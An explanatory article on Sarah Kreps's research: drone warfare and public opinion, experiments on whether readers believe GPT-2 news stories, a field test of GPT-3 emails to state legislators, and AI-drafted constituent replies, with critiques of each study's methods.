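# Sarah Kreps on AI-Generated Misinformation, Security and Policy

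## Who is Sarah Kreps, and what did she study before AI?

Sarah Kreps is an American political scientist who studies how new technologies affect war, public opinion and democratic government. At Cornell University she holds a named chair in government and directs the Tech Policy Institute in the Brooks School of Public Policy. In AI research she is known mainly for experiments on machine-written text. Early experiments, done with OpenAI, tested whether readers believe computer-written news stories, and a later one tested whether state legislators answer computer-written letters. Before that she worked for about a decade on drones and on how democracies pay for their wars. That earlier work already used the survey methods of her AI studies and shared their concern with democratic accountability.

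Kreps came to technology through the military. She served as an active-duty officer in the US Air Force from 1999 to 2003, buying advanced surveillance technology and later specializing in European and African affairs. She then analyzed requirements for space-based intelligence at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites. She earned a doctorate at Georgetown University, joined Cornell in 2008 and became a full professor in 2019. eCornell's *Sarah Kreps*, a university biography, lists eight books by her. The first, *Coalitions of Convenience* (2011), is about whether the United States brings allies along when it intervenes abroad.

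### The Tech Policy Institute

Kreps became director of Cornell's Tech Policy Lab in 2020 and of its Tech Policy Institute in 2022. She founded the institute because "technologies and strategies were moving faster than the policy wheels could turn," she explained in India Education Diary's *Cornell University’s Brooks School Tech Policy Institute Explores Intersection of National Security*. The institute has research hubs on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, cryptocurrency, supercomputing and drones, and it tries to bring engineers and social scientists together with officials and companies.

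The funding Cornell has made public is for particular projects. The Jain Family Institute, a research nonprofit, paid for a paper in which Kreps and the doctoral student Adi Rao set out a framework for regulating AI, and the two have also worked with Microsoft Research on AI policy. NATO's science program gave Cornell's institute $65,000 in April 2024 to study military drones on land, at sea and in the air, according to Cornell University's *BTPI leads NATO policy work on drone warfare* (2024). James Patton Rogers, the institute's executive director, leads that project with Dominika Kunertova of ETH Zurich to advise NATO members on drones and defenses against them. In 2024, Kreps joined a study of threats to semiconductor supply chains, with support from the US Department of Defense. The institute has also announced on Feedbagel a two-year survey project on financial privacy with the Bitcoin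 Policy Institute, where Kreps is a senior fellow.

### Wars that cost the public little

Kreps made her name studying drones. The United States carried out about 50 counterterrorism drone strikes from 2001 to 2008 and about 450 from 2009 to 2014, according to *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag published *Drone Warfare* in 2014, at the end of that rise. They were concerned that drones could weaken democratic accountability. Citizens of a democracy have a reason to question a war when their own soldiers die in it, and leaders who expect such questions have a reason to hold back. Drones keep pilots out of danger, but that also removes one of the things that make the public pay attention, and secrecy about the strikes makes scrutiny harder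 still. The book also considered how international rules might restrain such weapons.

Barack Obama, who had ordered most of the strikes, came to share the worry. In a 2018 lecture, Kreps quoted his 2016 warning about a future president "who can carry on perpetual wars all over the world," many of them covert and without democratic debate.

*Taxing Wars* (2018) makes the same kind of argument about money. When a government raises taxes to fund a war, citizens pay during the fighting, but when it borrows, they pay later and may hardly notice the cost in the meantime. Kreps argued that the United States has moved from war taxes to borrowing, and that the public has lost an incentive to ask what its wars are for. The book also covers Britain and France, according to Catholic University of America's *Sarah Kreps*.

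Both books depend on the claim that the public watches a war less closely when it bears less of the burden. The claim is plausible but hard to establish from history, because wars that place a light burden on the public differ from those that place a heavy one in many other ways. A separate argument for drones, unrelated to escaping scrutiny, is that a more accurate weapon may kill fewer bystanders. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a book on how drones affect public attitudes, describes the arguments on the subject as resting largely on anecdote. Citizens might also object to a war because it is illegal or because of whom it kills, and not only because of the burden on themselves. Kreps had begun to test that possibility in 2013.

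### The drone-strike experiments

Polls from 2011 to 2014 showed consistently high American support for drone strikes. Kreps suspected that the wording of the questions partly explained this. Pollsters asked about strikes on "suspected terrorists" or "high-level terrorism suspects" and left out disputed matters such as whether the dead were terrorists and whether the strikes were lawful. In an experiment she described on Good Authority, a political science site, she used nine versions of the question. They varied the doubts raised about the people hit (none, whether they were combatants, or harm to civilians) and about legal authority (none, under domestic law, or under international law). Support was about 52 percent among people who read the plain version and between 27 and 29 percent among those who read about uncertain targets or civilian harm. Doubts about legal authority had no statistically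 significant effect.

The law professor Charles Dunlap criticized the sample and wording of the survey that found this drop. Kreps had recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people for small online tasks. Its workers are younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. In *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes*, published by Just Security, Kreps and the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace acknowledged the skew but argued that it matters less when comparing groups than when estimating national opinion. They also reweighted the sample to a different balance of Democrats and Republicans and got similar results.

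Kreps and Wallace's defense of the wording is less convincing. One version of the question said the strikes had "often caused a number of civilian casualties." They pointed out that even the lowest of the main estimates put civilians at about 7 percent of the dead. That is evidence that civilians died, but not that "often" is a neutral word, and the wording may explain some of the fall in support.

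By then the two had run a second experiment with a better sample, which became Kreps and Wallace (2016), *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*. The survey firm GfK surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults in September 2013 (2,394 people, according to Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes*). This time respondents first read an argument attributed to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United Nations or Human Rights Watch. Each argument was about whether strikes work militarily, whether they violate other countries' sovereignty, or whether they do enough to protect civilians. The Joint Chiefs always defended the strikes and the other two always criticized them, as in the real debate. A control group answered without reading anything.

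Kreps and Wallace reported the results for general readers in openGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. Legal criticism from the United Nations or Human Rights Watch, whether about sovereignty or about civilians, lowered approval by 6 to 8 percent. When the same critics said that the strikes did not work, approval fell by about half as much. The government's arguments made little difference either way, even though respondents found the government more credible than Human Rights Watch. Perhaps most people had already heard the government's case and taken it into account.

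So the public is not indifferent to a war that places no burden on it, which weakens the bleaker reading of *Drone Warfare*. But the effect, a shift of about 7 percent, is modest and far smaller than the drop of 23 to 25 points in the first experiment. Part of the difference is probably due to design. The first study's question presented the doubts as facts, while the second study attributed them to critics, whom readers could disbelieve. Peace Science Digest concluded that the shift is more than enough to turn a majority against drones. Kreps and Wallace claimed only that it would split opinion much more evenly, and the polls of the time support their more cautious claim. Neither study followed people for weeks or exposed them to both sides.

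The experiment's design also has a gap. openGlobalRights' *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law?*, a reply on the same site, objected that Kreps and Wallace had looked at the casualties a strike inflicts but not at those the attacker might suffer. Older research holds that support for a war falls as a country's own losses mount. The argument of *Drone Warfare* rests on this mechanism, but the experiment did not test it, which would have required comparing drone strikes with missions that put American lives at risk.

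### Would drones change war between states?

By 2016 almost a dozen governments besides the United States had armed drones. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, disagreed with the many commentators who expected the spread of drones to make war more common or upset the balance of power. The drones of the day flew low and slowly, and any country with decent air defenses could shoot them down. The American record in Pakistan and Yemen was therefore a poor guide, since nobody there was in a position to do so. In her 2018 lecture Kreps added that few other countries could copy the American campaign, because it relied on many overseas bases and long-range aircraft.

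The three worked through the consequences case by case in a shorter article, *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016). Drones would remain useful against terrorists in places without air defenses. They would matter little in a war between states, and would be poor tools for threatening another government, because a threat works only if the attacker can carry it out. Along a disputed border they might even help keep the peace, since a country that can watch its neighbor's troops is harder to surprise.

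The authors were more worried about what governments might do at home. Soldiers have often refused to fire on their fellow citizens, and a dictator with drones needs far fewer soldiers who are willing to do it. Militant groups would benefit too, because a small drone carrying explosives can replace a suicide bomber. The Islamic State had killed two Kurdish soldiers with such a drone in October 2016. This assessment covered "current-generation" drones. Swarms, stealth and higher speed could change it in the medium to long term, they wrote.

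The political scientist Michael Boyle challenged the article in the same journal, and its authors replied, in Boyle, Horowitz and colleagues (2017), *Correspondence*. Later events are a stronger objection to the article. In Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, two of the three original authors pointed to Azerbaijan, which had just used armed drones in its war with Armenia. Russia's invasion of Ukraine followed. Horowitz now speaks of an "era of precise mass in war," in which countries can make accurate weapons cheaply and in quantity, and he called Ukraine the best illustration of it in Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*. Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* reports that in 2026 the United States used its own cheap one-way attack drone, a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136, against Iran.

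In their 2016 analysis, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann assumed that the typical drone was a costly aircraft that had to survive over enemy territory and return. A drone that is itself the bomb does not need to return, and if it is cheap enough, an army can lose most of those it launches and still benefit overall. They had anticipated this kind of weapon but expected militants and lone attackers to use it, and did not foresee that large armies would adopt it within a few years.

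Their claim that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" still has support, but their prediction that drones would have a minimal impact on wars between states has not held up. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine without giving either side a decisive edge, partly because each kept adapting to the other. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, goes further in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), arguing that the new weapons are changing military doctrine itself.

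Kreps's later writing on drones reflects the war in Ukraine. In *Drones in modern war* (Kreps and Lushenko, 2023), she and Paul Lushenko considered whether drones are, in the words of the subtitle, "evolutionary, revolutionary, or both." She and Rogers published *Drones* (2025), the second edition of her 2016 introduction to the subject. It includes a chapter on ground and sea drones and a discussion of lethal autonomous weapons. Oxford University Press, in its description of the book, calls drones one of the most effective weapons of the Russia-Ukraine war.

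### Terms used in the AI studies

Kreps's work on AI begins in 2019, with language models. Engineers train a language model on large amounts of text until it can continue a prompt by predicting the words likely to come next. The model adds a word or part of a word, then predicts again from the longer text, until it has written a paragraph or a whole article. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the numbers inside the model, called parameters. A model's size is roughly measured by how many parameters it has. GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, had up to 1.5 billion, and GPT-3, introduced a year later, had up to 175 billion. Training of this kind rewards text that resembles what people write, whether or not it is true.

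Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. Someone who invents a story about a shipwreck to stir up anger is producing disinformation, while someone who believes the story and shares it is spreading misinformation. Readers see the same words in both cases, so a study of what they believe can use the broader term.

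The drone studies were survey experiments, in which the researcher shows different texts to randomly chosen groups and compares their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. But people's survey answers may differ from what they do. A field experiment gets closer to behavior because the researcher randomly varies what people receive in their ordinary work or life and records how they act, for example by sending different emails to public offices and counting the replies. The researcher usually cannot ask these people why they acted as they did, and they usually have not agreed to take part.

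## Could readers tell GPT-2's news stories from real ones?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) presented this "staged release" as a way to give OpenAI time to study each model before publishing a bigger one, and to give the public time to get used to distrusting what it reads. By August, however, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, which limited what the delay could achieve.

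OpenAI also recruited four research partners to study the larger models. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2, and teams at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin worked on bias and automatic detection. Cornell studied whether people would believe the text. Kreps did that work with Miles McCain, founder of the digital-rights group Politiwatch.

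In August, OpenAI cited their finding that 72 percent of one group of readers found a GPT-2 story credible, against 83 percent for a real New York Times article. It wrote that results like this made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models." In November, it had new credibility scores from Cornell, which were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Because the largest model scored only slightly higher than the next largest, OpenAI was now "more inclined to release" it.

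These positions are consistent. The August figures measured how believable GPT-2 was, and the November figures measured how much the largest model would add to what anyone could already download. But a company that compares each model only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. The bigger increase, 0.65 points, came with the 774-million-parameter model, which had been public for about two months when Kreps and McCain ran that survey in October.

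Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) reported the finished research in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* and disclosed its ties to OpenAI. The company had given them early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and Brundage worked there. Kreps paid for the studies from her own research funds. They wrote that she and McCain had no other relationships with interested parties, but both also co-wrote OpenAI's release report, and OpenAI generated the stories for the third experiment. The data and code are public, so others can check the analysis.

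### The North Korean ship

The first experiment used a Times story in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protests the American seizure of a cargo ship, the *Wise Honest*. The researchers gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences and had each of the three larger models write the rest 20 times. They kept the three or four most readable of each model's 20 versions. Respondents on Mechanical Turk read either the original or one of the GPT-2 versions and rated its credibility from "very" to "not at all." About 500 people took part for each model.

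Kreps and McCain first published the results for the 355-million-parameter model in *Foreign Affairs*, in an article available from Al Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. Between 58 and 72 percent of readers found the model's three stories credible, depending on the story. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible GPT-2 story was not statistically different. Solaiman and colleagues reported that about 75 percent of readers found stories from the two larger models credible, which was not statistically different from the figure for the real Times article. One story from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article.

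Even the hand-picked stories contained plain mistakes. The article's *Appendix* (2020) prints the stories that respondents read, and they include two errors that it says the researchers had screened out. One is the claim that Representative Ted Lieu chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee," which does not exist. The other is that "DPRK," the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. If anything, these errors make the result more striking, because most readers of those stories still called them credible.

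In their abstract, Kreps and colleagues concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text." The experiment does not quite show that, because the researchers did not ask respondents whether a person or a machine had written the story. Readers can believe a story they suspect a machine wrote, or think a human author is lying. The press soon overlooked this distinction. MIT Technology Review reported that readers had believed GPT-2's outputs to be "genuine news articles" nearly as often as articles from the Times.

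Other researchers asked readers directly whether a person or a machine had written a passage. In one test that Solaiman and colleagues summarized, Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as chance. University students who had first gone through several examples as a group did much better. So the conclusion is probably right for untrained readers of GPT-2, but the better evidence for it comes from other researchers' work.

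The GPT-2 stories also had an advantage, since each opened with real Times sentences about a real event. The design was based on a disinformation campaign that Kreps and McCain imagined, in which a person writes a false opening and GPT-2 supplies the body text that makes it look like news. But the opening they used was true, so the experiment did not test the question that matters most for misinformation, which is whether GPT-2's text could make readers believe a false opening.

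The experiments also included no fake news written by people, so the results cannot show whether GPT-2 was better or worse at writing it than Russia's human trolls. The nearest evidence at the time came from GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI cited research showing that GROVER's articles could be more plausible than human-written propaganda.

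### Immigration, party and a warning label

The second experiment used a subject on which Americans already disagreed, the caravans of Central American migrants heading for the US border in 2018 and 2019. The researchers took one story each from the Huffington Post (left), the Associated Press (center) and Fox News (right). The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model wrote 20 continuations of each story's opening sentence, and two people ranked them to pick the best. This gave three versions of each story: the original, the GPT-2 version, and the GPT-2 version under a disclaimer. Each of the 1,506 respondents read one of the nine texts. The disclaimer warned of "false or misleading information," possibly including doctored images, false attributions and AI-generated content.

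Partisans found the original story from their own side the most credible, even though the outlets' names did not appear. The disclaimer made Democrats more doubtful of the left-leaning story, lowering their average rating from 2.86 to 2.51 on a four-point scale, a statistically significant drop. Republicans readily accepted the warning on the Huffington Post story but, according to the article, were unmoved by the same warning on the Fox story.

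That last claim is weak. The Republicans' rating of the Fox-based story also fell, from 3.02 to 2.71, a drop of 0.31 compared with 0.35 for the Democrats. Only 28 percent of the sample was Republican, or about 47 Republicans per text compared with 78 Democrats, and a drop of a given size is harder to tell from chance in a smaller group. The figures are just as compatible with both parties reacting alike.

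No group read a real story with a warning on it, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning makes people doubt false stories more than true ones, as a useful label would. It can show only that people trust a story less after a warning that it may be false, which they might do with any story. The warning is also worded so broadly that its effect does not show how people respond to learning that a machine wrote something.

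No version of the story changed whether respondents wanted more or less immigration, or whether they favored extending the wall on the Mexican border. In a summary for the American Political Science Association, Kreps and colleagues reasonably concluded that a story that sounds credible does not necessarily persuade readers, "at least not on the topics we studied." Opinions about the border wall were hard to change in 2019. GPT-2's writing was also unpersuasive, and its version of the Associated Press story strays at the end to a meeting held by Ukraine's president.

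Kreps and McCain did not find the null result very reassuring. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they pointed out that Russia's propagandists in 2016 had wanted to entrench people's attitudes more than to change them. They also worried that noise might make citizens stop listening to the news altogether. The first point fits badly with their own data, since stories that matched a reader's politics did not harden opinions either, though one article may be too little to do that. The second worry is more plausible, but a survey in which each person reads a single story cannot test it.

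### Stories without an editor

The hand-picked stories showed what GPT-2 could do at its best with a human editor. A large campaign might not want to pay for an editor, so the researchers did without one in the third experiment. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of the three models, all continuing the first sentence of the Times article about the ship. A simple program deleted leftover advertisements and unfinished last lines. Kreps and McCain then drew 200 stories per model at random and gave each of about 600 readers a different one.

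This time they measured credibility by asking readers to rate how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each from 1 to 4. They added the three ratings and subtracted 2 to get a score from 1 to 10. The article reports 6.93 for the largest model, which corresponds to a total of 8.93 before the subtraction, or an average of just under 3 out of 4 per question. The average reader therefore found an unedited GPT-2 story "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear. This experiment did not include a real article for comparison.

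In their comments, many readers said they could not follow the story's logic, and one noticed that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Readers who had spotted errors or missing sources often still judged the story credible because it seemed plausible, and some reasoned that anything was possible with Donald Trump as president. Several suspected "fake news," but Solaiman and colleagues reported that none of them doubted that the author was human. This is better evidence on detection than the ratings in the first experiment, although few people in 2019 would have thought of a machine without being prompted.

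The release report gives the smallest of the three models a mean of 6.07, but the article gives it 6.65. The other two means barely differ between the publications. Neither the article nor its *Appendix* explains the change, and a slightly different sample cannot account for it. The report counts 200 readers for this model and the appendix 203, and three extra readers who all gave perfect scores would have raised the mean only to 6.13. The appendix's statistical comparison of the models shows a gap between the small and medium models far larger than either set of means would suggest.

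The case for diminishing returns depends on which figures are right. In the 2019 figures, credibility rises by 0.65 from the small model to the medium one and then by only 0.19. In the article's figures, the first increase is 0.07 and the second is larger, so returns don't diminish. The spread of ratings in the appendix suggests that a difference of less than about 0.4 between two groups of this size could easily be chance. If 6.65 is right, then, the experiment found no clear difference between any of the models.

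### Did larger models bring diminishing returns?

The article also forecast that even larger models would make the text little more credible. This was a long extrapolation even on the 2019 figures, which covered three models, the largest about four times the size of the smallest. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, came out before the article did. Kreps and McCain were less optimistic in their Brookings piece, where they called GPT-3 "orders of magnitude more powerful" and expected the challenge to democratic debate to grow.

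The forecast of diminishing returns may well have been right about credibility. If a hand-picked GPT-2 story is already as credible as one from the Times, a better model has little room to improve on it. But larger models could also write credible stories without a person to pick the best ones, hold a conversation and argue for a position. There is now strong evidence against diminishing returns in their ability to argue.

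In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in live text conversations. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked with a model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament. They also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

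The AI's advantage came largely from supplying more information faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* and its summary, Kreps and her co-authors had suggested a different way that credible text might become persuasive, which was tailoring it to particular groups.

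*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behavior. Earlier work had found shifts of 10 points or more in the attitudes people reported in surveys.

The later studies show that the null result of 2019 was about GPT-2's articles and doesn't extend to machine-written text in general. They don't refute that result, because a long conversation with a current model is a very different treatment from a half-coherent article about migrants. The later studies also mostly covered issues on which people were more open to argument than Americans were on the border wall.

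Whether any of this threatens elections is a separate question. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They thought a larger supply of false stories would change little, since such stories were already cheap to make and only a small minority of people read many of them. That is a good argument against the scenario in the *Foreign Affairs* article, where automated stories flood the internet, but a weaker one against fears about persuasive chatbots. The people in these experiments had signed up to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

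OpenAI's release report recommended public education based on the Cornell surveys. The second experiment gives this some support. College graduates were less credulous than other readers, and people who read news online every day were better at telling the GPT-2 stories from the originals, according to the *Appendix*. But education and reading habits are correlated with many other differences between people, and readers who doubt everything will also doubt true stories. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Teaching people to resist persuasion is probably more useful now than teaching them to spot machine-written text, since someone who opens a chatbot already knows that a machine is writing.

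## Can legislators tell AI-written letters from constituents' own?

Legislators can learn from an opinion poll what voters think about gun control. Letters also show how strongly people in the district feel, because few take the trouble to write unless an issue matters to them. Kreps and her Cornell colleague Douglas Kriner, who studies American political institutions, warned in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that language models weaken this signal. Anyone can now use a model to produce a thousand different letters with almost no effort.

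Astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, is older than language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its plan to roll back net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. One campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of them, and a college student who supported the rules used a script to submit 7 million more. Both were easy to detect, because only 6 percent of all the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38 percent. Cornell's press release *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) attributes the comments to language models, but that seems unlikely because a language model would have written a new text each time.

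### The emails to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner ran their field experiment in 2020. Cornell students wrote emails to state legislators on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education, taking a left-wing or a right-wing position. The researchers gave GPT-3 one student letter for each side of each issue, 12 in all, and had it write 100 new letters modeled on each. A program then sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 legislators, or between four and five each. Students had written about half of the emails and GPT-3 the other half. The researchers invented the senders, making up their names from lists of common American first and last names.

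The results appeared in *New Media & Society* in March 2023. Offices answered 17.3 percent of the students' emails and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, a small but statistically significant gap of 1.9 percentage points. The researchers sent about 16,000 emails of each kind, and in a sample that large, chance rarely produces a gap of more than about 0.8 points. (This rough calculation treats every email as independent, although each legislator received several.) So the offices almost certainly did respond less to GPT-3, but a campaign could make up the difference by sending 12 percent more letters, which would cost next to nothing.

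On guns and health, the two response rates were virtually identical. On education, GPT-3 did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, it did worse, by about 4 percentage points according to Brookings. These comparisons are less precise than the overall one. If the emails were divided evenly among the issues, each issue had about 2,700 letters of each kind, and chance could move the gap by 2 points either way. GPT-3 could therefore have a real disadvantage on guns or health as large as the overall average that the comparison failed to detect. The differences between issues may also reflect which student letters GPT-3 was given as examples.

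Afterwards the researchers explained the study to legislators, and several wrote back about what had made them suspicious. Some ignored any email that did not identify the writer as a local constituent. Others had districts so small that an unfamiliar name was enough to raise doubts. A legislator from a less affluent district said that constituents there "write like they talk," but that the letters were formal, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. GPT-3 also made mistakes, as in a letter from "Rebecca Johnson," who called herself a single father.

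The New Republic article, by a former congressman, prints the opening paragraphs of two letters on guns, one written by a student and the other by GPT-3, but reverses the attributions that Brookings gives. This was probably a clerical error, but nothing in the prose would have alerted an editor to it.

### Does a reply mean that the office was fooled?

Kreps and Kriner assumed that busy legislators would not answer a clearly robotic message, so they used the response rate to measure credibility. Earlier researchers had used response rates to look for discrimination, by writing to officials under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names. An official who ignores one group's letters is treating that group worse, so those studies measured discrimination directly. The response rate is a less direct measure of credibility, because an office can reply to a letter without believing that a person wrote it.

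A reply doesn't always mean that the legislator believed the letter. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) quotes a conservative legislator's reply to a GPT-3 letter from "Rebecca Johnson." The legislator agreed with her about guns and asked for a meeting, but also asked whether her name was really Rebecca. A count of replies would include this one as a success for GPT-3, even though the legislator had noticed its mistake. Another GPT-3 letter, from "Margaret," a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, seems to have been believed, since a legislator thanked her by name for supporting access to reproductive health care.

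A missing reply is just as ambiguous, since offices also did not answer 83 percent of the students' letters. Officials have many reasons for not replying. Schiff (2026), in *Disagreement driven disengagement?*, found some evidence that local policymakers are more willing to answer through channels they think their own supporters use.

A larger problem is that the experiment contained no letters from real constituents. The students' emails were also fakes, sent under invented names by people who mostly lived elsewhere. Most of the clues legislators described, such as a missing hometown or an unknown surname, would expose a student's letter as readily as GPT-3's. An office that threw out every letter from a stranger would have thrown out both kinds and added nothing to the gap between them. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 imitated a constituent nearly as well as a Cornell student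 did, but how either compares with a real constituent remains unknown.

Kreps and Kriner also did not measure whether any legislator changed a vote or took up an issue. They concluded that legislators are "potentially susceptible" to misuse of the technology, and their data don't support a much stronger claim. To test this directly, researchers would have to send some legislators many letters on one side of an issue and then follow their votes, which few universities would allow.

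### Deceiving officials for research

Even the milder experiment deceived legislators in the way Kreps and Kriner feared malicious actors would. Some deception was unavoidable because offices that knew about the test would have read their mail differently. Kreps and Kriner acknowledged the ethical concern, and the university gave the design an extra review, Gothamist reports. Before sending anything, the researchers also called about 30 offices in seven states to ask how much email they received. Gothamist says the researchers debriefed some of the legislators afterwards, while The New Republic says they debriefed all of them.

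Daniel Linville, who chaired the technology committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, was not satisfied. Many state legislators share a small staff or have none, and they answer constituents around their day jobs. *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), an opinion column in The Intermountain, called the legislators "victims" and said Linville also had questions about the faking of constituents but could not get the professors to respond. The column wrongly describes all the letters as AI-generated, but that error does not affect either complaint.

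Each office lost little time. Participants in a later Cornell study took about five and a half minutes to answer a constituent's email. At that rate, the roughly 5,300 replies took about 480 hours in all, or four minutes per legislator, not counting reading time. The researchers also varied the letters' political slant at random, so the emails should not have pushed legislators as a group left or right. That seems a small burden for learning how exposed these offices are. But the extra review and the debriefing do not answer Linville's second complaint, and the researchers owed a reply to the officials whose time they had taken.

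### Using AI to answer constituents

Kreps also studied whether language models could help legislators' offices answer constituent mail. In two experiments published in 2023, she and Maurice Jakesch, also at Cornell, compared standard, AI-assisted and fully AI-written replies, with and without disclosure of the AI. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarizes the result as an increase in trust, because AI lets offices answer more people more personally. The summary of a talk by Kreps at Stanford HAI, a research institute, is more cautious and stresses disclosure and human accountability for the reply.

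A second study looked at the people writing the replies. For *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), Fu, Newman and colleagues, including Jakesch and Kreps, recruited 120 people interested in politics to play a legislator's staff. Each answered three letters that citizens had sent to real officials, on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. Forty wrote unaided, 40 could ask GPT-3 for sentences, and 40 could ask it for a full draft to edit. Another 1,000 people then rated how "helpful and reasonable" these replies were, along with unedited GPT-3 drafts and the generic automatic replies that legislators had sent in an earlier Cornell field study.

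| Type of reply | Average time for three replies | Share of text from GPT-3 | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written unaided | 16.4 minutes | None | 0.57 |
| Sentence suggestions | 15.8 minutes | 51% | 0.60 |
| Full draft, edited | 8.5 minutes | 76% | 0.69 |
| GPT-3 alone | – | 100% | 0.62 |
| Generic automatic reply | – | – | 0.24 |

Full drafts halved the writing time and produced the most helpful replies. Sentence suggestions saved almost no time, probably because people had to choose among five options, but those writers felt more strongly that the emails were their own. For an overworked office, the most important comparison may be with the automatic reply, which even unedited GPT-3 text beat by a wide margin.

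Half the raters saw a label on the AI replies saying that an AI tool had generated parts of them. With the label, edited drafts scored 0.65 instead of 0.69, a drop that could be due to chance, and unedited drafts scored 0.56 instead of 0.62. The paper treats the second drop as uncertain too, with a p-value of 0.07 (the usual threshold for significance is 0.05). But the test statistic printed beside it, 2.67, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, so the 0.07 is probably a misprint and the drop is probably real. Even with the label, edited drafts scored higher than replies people had written unaided.

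Nobody checked whether the replies stated a legislator's actual position, though accuracy on this matters more in politics than in customer service. Participants sent a quarter of the full drafts unchanged, and one complained that most of the suggested sentences began with "I agree!" A real staff member who sent such a sentence could commit the legislator to a policy. Participants were less comfortable with their own legislators using such a system than with using it for their own email.

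Members of Congress and their staff were using chatbots to sort constituent mail and draft amendments by August 2026, though these questions had not been settled, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

### Representation, accountability and trust

Later in 2023 Kreps and Kriner published an essay on what generative AI could do to democracy. Extending their field experiment, they argue that representation suffers when officials cannot tell real letters from fake ones, because they lose track of what their constituents want. The same goes for agencies that invite comments on proposed rules. Voters can hold officials accountable only if they know what those officials did, and a steady supply of false stories, tailored to particular groups, could leave them judging officials by things they never did. Russian operatives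 made small grammatical errors in their posts in 2016, but anyone using ChatGPT can write like a native speaker.

The third danger is a loss of trust, a worry Kreps had already raised in her work on GPT-2. She and Kriner argued that people may come to believe only their own party, and that officials may come to doubt genuine letters.

The field experiment supports the first of these three claims, within the limits already described. The second fit poorly with Kreps's own finding that credible GPT-2 stories did not change readers' opinions, though later research on persuasive chatbots has made it more plausible. The third, about trust, is the hardest to study, because people's awareness of AI letters could damage trust even if few such letters exist.

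Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, have begun to test that possibility. In June 2023, in *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy*, they surveyed American adults and warned some of them that mass AI-generated messages could make politicians doubt whether a human had written to them. Compared with a control group, those who were warned expected legislators to pay less attention to email and expected email to have less influence on policy. They still supported using AI to write to politicians. The survey measured what citizens expect of legislators, who may behave differently. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) outlines a further experiment on whether knowing about AI letters changes people's intention to write. If it does, offices could receive less genuine mail even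 if they can still recognize it.

### Faked comments in 2025 and 2026

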